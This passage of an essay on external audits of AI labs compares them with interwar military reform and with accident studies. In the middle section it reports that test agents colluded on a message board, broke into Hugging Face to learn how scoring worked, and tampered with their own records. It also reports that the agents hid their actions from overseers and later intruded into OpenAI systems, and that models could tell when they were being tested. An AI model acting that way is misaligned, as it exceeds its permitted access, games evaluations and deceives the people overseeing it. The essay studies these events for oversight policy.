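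Rank mattered as well. Jacobs could report a problem but could not make the bureau investigate. Lockwood, an admiral, could spare a submarine and several torpedoes, but the bureau did not answer to him either, so he needed King. Of the five steps from warning to rule, the captains' reports failed at the fourth, when the bureau declined to act on them. The net made the fault much harder to deny, and King could order the bureau to deal with it.

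But the trial had tested only the torpedoes' depth. Once crews corrected for that, more torpedoes exploded before they reached the target, because the magnetic exploder was unreliable too. Admiral Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch it off in June 1943. By then Lockwood commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, and his old force in Australia was under Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder. Christie had his submarines keep using it for several more months.

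The torpedoes then had to explode on contact, but often failed to. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese whaling ship and fired one torpedo after another into its side at close range, without an explosion. The captain took his last torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood had torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs in Hawaii and dummy warheads dropped from a crane onto a steel plate. The exploder failed in about seven out of ten square hits because the impact jammed the firing pin, so careful aim had made failure more likely. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin, and by the autumn the Navy had a torpedo that usually worked, almost two years after Jacobs's report.

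The depth fault had helped to hide the others, because a contact exploder can't work if the torpedo passes well under the ship. Correcting each fault revealed the next, and each time somebody had to be willing to start a new inquiry.

### What makes an audit useful?

In an external audit, people the lab does not employ examine its models, records or conduct. The naval cases suggest that an audit needs independence above all. The Bureau of Ordnance was judging its own weapon, and Christie's loyalty to the exploder shows how long judging one's own work can distort a decision. But the examiner need not be a complete outsider. Lockwood was a serving admiral, but he had not designed the torpedo and his career did not depend on the people who had.

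Test conditions have to resemble real use. Umpires' rules misled submarine captains, and light practice heads on torpedoes misled the engineers at Newport. Tests of AI models have a similar problem. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. An auditor also needs the original records, because a summary from the people under examination may leave out whatever they did not think important.

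Publication lets others find mistakes in an audit. The Navy's Fleet Problems were not open to the public, but hundreds of officers with different loyalties heard the critiques. Someone must also have a duty to act on the result. In a 1938 exercise, the *Saratoga*'s aircraft surprised Pearl Harbor, and Japanese carriers did so in a real attack in December 1941. The Navy's umpires could rule that the simulated attack had succeeded, but the Army was mainly responsible for defending the base.

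An auditor's access and freedom to publish can conflict when the lab being audited decides whom to let in. The lab may limit what an auditor sees unless the auditor agrees not to publish all of it.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to the first public test of such an arrangement. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. OpenAI had planned on two days at the end of July. After the investigators questioned whether the data was complete, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them more data.

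OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI requested the question of whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement left out what in training had caused the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. So although the alert of 27 June fell within the period, the investigators had no mandate to ask why the staff on call let the test continue.

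METR had already listed what a proper inquiry needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that list with what the investigators had.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the activity |
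| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90 per cent of agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data | None, since causes in training were out of scope |

Even so, the investigators changed the public account of the attack. According to early reports, the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had a way to produce the required answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had got their answers. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most of those whose reasoning the investigators examined knew that the attack was outside their task. Hiding the answers better might have been a sufficient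 remedy if the agents had only wanted answers, but they were trying to avoid being caught.

These findings were hard to check. The message board alone held about 1.2 million entries, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Some agents had also tampered with parts of their own records, apparently on a small scale.

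Critics objected to almost all the terms. They thought the team was too small and the period too short, and asked why no outsider had examined the agents' earlier activity or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Some concluded that the report wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could decline to invite the same investigators next time. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not examine how the cooperation began.

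The investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that METR depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also state that the report points out every OpenAI redaction important to those conclusions.

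That is a reasonable defence of the findings, and refusing to take part would probably have left the public with only OpenAI's version. But anyone who makes this defence largely accepts the critics' point about the arrangement. Lockwood, by contrast, did not have to worry that the Bureau of Ordnance would deny him further access to torpedoes.

OpenAI drew partly on the investigation for its technical report, and the return visits show that the investigators could get better data by criticising the data they had. They did not get to assess the remedies, and no public evidence links their findings to a particular new rule at the company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that relying on more secure test environments alone was a "losing battle" because agents would keep getting better at finding holes in them. She wanted rules that applied to every lab, which no lab could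 adopt by itself.

### How fast is Anthropic moving?

Anthropic has given METR much more access, though the terms have changed several times. Earlier, METR mainly reviewed the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about how much AI was speeding up research, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the risk.

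The arrangements METR disclosed that autumn varied a good deal.

| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Ten business days with the model, 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it |
| Review of the August risk report on misalignment, October | One internal document | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
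| Assessment of AI's effect on research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information, and did |
| Access announced on 15 October | Company laptops, offices and internal tools for six staff | No veto; redactions only in set categories |

METR (2026) describes the September test as preliminary. The test relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied, so METR would have had trouble detecting anything the company had overlooked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight" for a similar reason.

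The access announced in October is closer to what the naval cases support. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outsiders should understand Anthropic's systems nearly as well as the company does, and that evaluators should not hold its shares. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end its access, while a bank cannot remove its examiners.

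EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Lockwood's second trial persuaded people because it repeated the first, but a second team could not easily repeat an audit that depends on private conversations and confidential data.

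The November assessment is the most consequential of these audits so far. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could leave people less time to notice and correct dangers. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

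METR's people had not expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An audit that changes the auditors' minds is more convincing than one that confirms what they already thought, but readers can't see exactly what changed them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

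Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a lab's best methods in the name of safety could speed up the race. But keeping the evidence private means the public has to trust METR. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

METR used the same access to check Anthropic's August risk report against the confidential version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up and probably too high, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up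 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been defensible, but it left out doubts that its staff had written down. The omission probably mattered, because the company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

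METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not accept METR's suggestion that it might have crossed the threshold in the summer. Anthropic may have been about to announce this anyway, and a company selling shares has its own legal reasons to disclose such things. But METR's criticism had made the August wording hard to maintain. Of all the audits here, this one most plausibly changed a lab's formal position, and it helped that Anthropic had defined the threshold in writing beforehand.

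### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government, so labs do not control its budget. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart reported that testers had routinely got past the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using methods that were already public. Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier, and the two institutes stressed that they were not judging whether it was safe to release.

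The institute has had more effect when it found a specific weakness that a company could fix. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do tasks online. Some of the reports led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how the company enforced its policies. Anthropic reported the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a weakness, rather than fixing only that weakness.

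Like Lockwood's, these findings were easy to reproduce and hard to blame on the person reporting them. Acting on them also required little sacrifice. A company that repairs a filter can still launch its model, perhaps on the planned day, so its willingness to make the repair is weak evidence of how it would treat a finding that meant cancelling the launch.

The institute also depends on labs for access to their models. Several leading companies agreed in November 2023 that governments should be able to test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding. Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, according to Time. British ministers have another reason to avoid a quarrel with the labs, because they have signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to encourage investment and bring AI into public services.

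Six American companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The auditors will have a similar difficulty, and they will also be paid by the companies they audit. They may find serious faults, and managers may fix many of them. But if an auditor concludes that a training run should stop and the managers disagree, the accord gives no one outside the company the power King had over the Bureau of Ordnance.

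## How far can AI labs be compared with interwar armed forces?

An obvious objection to the comparison is that it equates opposite requests. People who warn about AI models usually want their employer to hold something back, whereas Mitchell, Moffett and Guderian wanted their services to adopt something new, and Admiral King and the Bureau of Ordnance both wanted a torpedo that worked.

An officer who wants armoured divisions needs money, posts and years of support from above, while a researcher who wants to postpone a launch needs only one person with the authority to agree, but may have to ask again before the next launch. Military reformers can also demonstrate what they are offering, as Mitchell tried to do by bombing the *Ostfriesland*, whereas a researcher cannot show people an accident that a delay prevented.

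Many safety warnings ask for something new. Two OpenAI employees who emailed executives wanted better monitoring, which costs money and needs staff. Safety cases and dissent panels are new practices too. Theories about how armies adopt new methods apply fairly well to these requests, but less well to requests simply to stop something.

### When resistance was right

Some people in military history were also right to resist a new idea, though scholars have paid them little attention. Rosen wrote that he had searched for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and found none. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that innovation can weaken an armed force, most often when its commitments have outgrown its resources. Such a force may give up methods that work before it knows whether the new ones will. Posen had allowed for this possibility, and Tuck (2023) quotes his warning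 that neither innovation nor stability is good in itself.

Kuo's main example is the British tank force. After the First World War, Britain had to police about a quarter of the world's land with an army that had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000 in two years. Tank enthusiasts said that formations almost entirely of tanks could win a European war, put down distant rebellions and even disperse rioters with fewer soldiers. Fuller thought one of his proposed divisions would be worth at least four existing ones in a major war.

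Several people saw the flaw. R.J. Collins, who commanded the Experimental Mechanised Force, warned that anti-tank weapons and artillery could stop such formations. A general staff memorandum criticised tank attacks made without enough supporting fire. The military writer Victor Germains made similar points in public, and the *Army Quarterly* dismissed them as "theoretical rather than practical". Even so, the Army's last pre-war design for an armoured division had only one infantry battalion.

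In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, German commanders lured British tanks towards anti-tank guns and destroyed many of them. Kuo notes that the British usually had more tanks and more artillery, but had not trained the two to work together. Their results improved from July 1942, as they returned to the methods of 1918, with infantry and artillery leading and tanks in support. Kuo may give doctrine too much credit, since the British also received more anti-tank guns and a new commander that summer. Still, the critics had predicted how the tanks would fail, and it is unlikely that they were right by luck.

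The German army was better at rejecting a bad idea. In the 1920s some of its officers proposed using guerrillas to delay an invader until the army could mobilise. Guerrilla warfare failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929, and the army never adopted the plan. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, also examines American cases, including the divisions that the US Army reorganised for nuclear war in the 1950s.

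Collins and Germains resemble a lab's safety staff more than Mitchell does, because they wanted the Army to keep its existing protection until it had properly tested the alternative. Safety staff might similarly warn that managers are replacing human reviewers with AI monitors before anyone has shown that the monitors are good enough. Kuo's explanation for the mistake is harder to apply to the leading labs, because their money and computing power have been growing. It could still apply to their safety teams if the number of agents they have to watch is growing faster than the teams.

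Still, these critics expected tanks to fail, whereas many AI safety researchers may fear a model because it works. People who doubted later American weapons also expected them to fail. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun, then cancelled it in 2021, partly because its barrels wore out too quickly. Listening to sceptics would mainly have saved the Navy money. Kuo's work therefore shows that armed forces can be wrong to ignore calls for restraint, but it is less useful for understanding weapons that endanger everyone else.

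### One tank force, two histories

In Kuo's account, British generals believed their tank officers too readily. This contradicts B.H. Liddell Hart's version, which prevailed until the 1980s, in which conservative generals suppressed a few far-sighted tank officers. Posen and Kier also treated Britain as a country that had failed to innovate.

Both sides can use the same evidence. Sir George Milne's decision to break up the experimental force in November 1928 looks like a conservative ending a promising trial, but in the same month he proposed an armoured brigade very like the one Liddell Hart wanted. Fuller's loss of the command can look like the Army getting rid of a reformer, but Kuo thinks it more significant that Milne had offered him the job. The results of the 1927 manoeuvres are also open to argument. The force did well in several encounters, but Kuo counts the season's main exercise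 as a failure because an infantry division marched overnight and reached the high ground first.

Posen and Rosen similarly disagree about Britain's fighters, and Griffin writes that research on military innovation has become "even contradictory". Anyone with a firm opinion about AI labs could probably find an interwar case, or at least an interpretation of one, to support it. This seriously weakens the comparison, and adding more cases will not solve the problem if scholars cannot agree on what the existing ones show.

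Findings that hold under both Liddell Hart's and Kuo's interpretations are safer to rely on. One is that people with a strong prior belief found reasons to disregard unwelcome results. Liddell Hart thought the generals explained away the tanks' successes, while Kuo thinks the tank officers explained away the tanks' failures. When an infantry division defeated an armoured force in 1934, the Royal Tank Corps blamed the force's commander and kept its faith in tanks. Liddell Hart had earlier complained that umpires used flags to represent anti-tank guns, and that flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave". He had some reason to distrust the exercises, since the general who ran those of 1928 admitted designing them to expose the force's limitations. Managers at an AI lab could similarly find reasons to disregard a bad evaluation, and their critics could do the same with a good one.

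### Does history remember only the dissenters who were right?

Ludlow-Hewitt's warning about his gunners is worth quoting because the RAF's losses soon confirmed it. If he had been wrong, few historians would have had reason to look for his report. A collection of famous warnings can therefore make dissenters seem much more reliable than they usually are.

Studies of accidents have the same problem. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare AI labs with organisations responsible for three well-known technological failures. They chose those failures because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases show how organisations drift towards disaster but not how often they do.

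To see why the frequency matters, suppose a lab's staff raise 200 warnings a year and 5 per cent of them are right. A review upholds 80 per cent of the right warnings and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The lab pauses the activity whenever the review upholds a warning.

| | Right warnings | Wrong warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review upholds | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Review rejects | 2 | 171 | 173 |
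| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The review results in 27 holds, only 8 of which are justified. If each justified hold avoids a harm of *H* and every hold causes a loss of *C*, the policy is worthwhile when 8*H* is greater than 27*C*, so the harm must be more than about 3.4 times the loss from a hold.

So leaders who reject most warnings may be doing a good job. This review rejects 86.5 per cent of them and is nearly always right. It could still look reckless from outside, because the two mistaken rejections might end in public accidents, while nobody would notice the 171 correct ones. The eight justified holds might not look like successes either, since nobody could be sure what would have happened without them.

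But this arithmetic does not excuse leaders who reject warnings without a proper review. The figure of 3.4 depends on a review that can tell right warnings from wrong ones fairly well. If the lab held every activity that anyone warned about, it would order 200 holds to catch 10 real dangers, and the harm from each danger would have to be more than 20 times the cost of a hold to justify the policy. Without a good way to review warnings, managers will find it much harder to justify acting on them.

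The loss caused by a hold matters just as much. Two of the 173 rejected warnings were right, so holding for all 173 as well would be worthwhile only if the harm from ignoring a right warning were more than 86.5 times the loss from a hold. Cancelling a flagship model would rarely meet that standard, but pausing one hacking test for a few hours might easily meet it if continuing could lead to a break-in at another company. Leaders who turn down most requests to cancel a launch may be sensible, but they need a much better reason to turn down most requests for a short pause.

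These numbers are invented, and changing them changes the answer a good deal. If 20 per cent of warnings were right, the harm would need to be only 1.5 times the cost of a hold to justify one. If 1 per cent were right, it would need to be more than 13 times the cost. The share of warnings that are right depends on how managers treat staff. People who fear punishment may report only what they can prove, which would make their warnings more accurate on average but leave some real dangers unreported. The calculation is little help with human extinction, a harm so large that it would seem to justify a hold on almost any warning.

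### Profit, resignations, releases and users

Interwar armed forces worried about money, but they had no customers. A lab that delays a model loses sales, possibly to a competitor. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants caution. The pursuit of profit therefore makes most warnings harder to act on in a lab than in an army. The exception is a warning about a fault that customers would dislike, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

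Staff can also leave for a rival lab, which army officers could not do. The threat of leaving can strengthen a warning, but an actual departure weakens the position of the colleagues who stay, as Hirschman would expect. Departures do help outsiders learn about the labs. Barkett and colleagues note that former OpenAI staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders (who testified to the US Senate in 2024), have left an unusually public record of what they saw. Historians of the interwar forces often had to wait decades for private papers.

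Labs release new models every few months, so they can try out a new safety rule soon after writing it. The RAF had to wait for a war to find out whether its gunners could defend a bomber. But a short cycle leaves little time for careful inquiry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, while the US nuclear regulator's dissent procedure used to allow about six months for a decision. Barkett and colleagues point out that each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. With frequent releases, this reassurance builds up quickly. Short cycles probably favour warnings about specific faults that staff can check quickly over warnings about slower or less certain dangers.

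User feedback can help a lab correct some faults quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, whereas the British Army went through more than a year of defeats in the desert before it changed how it used tanks. Users make it easier to win an argument about a common, visible fault, but they can say almost nothing about a research model they have never used or a disaster that has not happened yet. Their satisfaction may even make people who worry about these risks seem alarmist. With rare disasters, a lab is much like an army in peacetime, because it may get no realistic test until the disaster itself.

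### What other industries explain better

The space shuttle *Challenger* disaster is a better guide than any army to what happens when an organisation repeats a risky activity. On 27 January 1986, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to fly. They feared cold weather would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the boosters. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F (12°C). Under pressure from NASA, Morton Thiokol's managers overruled them. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

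In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they had broken them. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights and made repairs, and the shuttle kept coming back safely, so NASA gradually came to accept the problem as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides up its work keeps information from people who need it, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

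Both ideas fit OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 well. Normalisation can explain why the June alert seemed routine, and structural secrecy can explain why the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. No interwar case fits both ideas as closely, because armies seldom got such quick and repeated reassurance that their methods were safe.

Vaughan's theory does not fit well with the executives who put the schedule ahead of two employees' concern about monitoring, since they at least knew about the concern. This difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a penalty might deter someone who knowingly takes a risk but will do little to change the mind of someone who sincerely believes the activity is safe.

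NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) described this as another case of normalised deviance. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because Vaughan wrote most of the chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. But the second accident does show that an organisation may keep the habits that led to a disaster, even a notorious one.

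Nuclear power is a more useful comparison for understanding confusing alerts. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor because their instruments seemed to contradict one another. Barkett and colleagues stress that staff had grown used to dealing with small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued, more bleakly, that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. If AI labs run systems of this kind, listening to staff will prevent only some accidents.

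AI labs assess their own products while racing competitors, which no interwar army had to do. The best parallel to this commercial pressure comes from aviation. Boeing updated its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft because it wanted to compete quickly with Airbus. During development it gave a piece of flight-control software more power over the plane and made that software depend on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled some of the agency's own engineers. Faulty sensor readings led to two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

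Comparisons with NASA and Boeing also have limits. An engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. NASA and Boeing had established standards to drift from, while labs are still writing theirs. However, labs employ many people to think about the dangers of AI, and they discuss those dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing discussed theirs. Accident studies provide less evidence than the military cases about how supporters of a new practice gain money, senior posts and lasting authority.

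Barkett and colleagues accept that what outsiders know about AI labs is consistent with either drift or learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they suggest looking at what prompts a lab to revise its safety policies. A lab that tightens them after discovering a new danger is probably learning, while one that loosens them after a competitor's launch is probably drifting. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule counts as learning on this test, because the company introduced it about five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI later relaxed the rule to catch up with Anthropic, that would count as drift.
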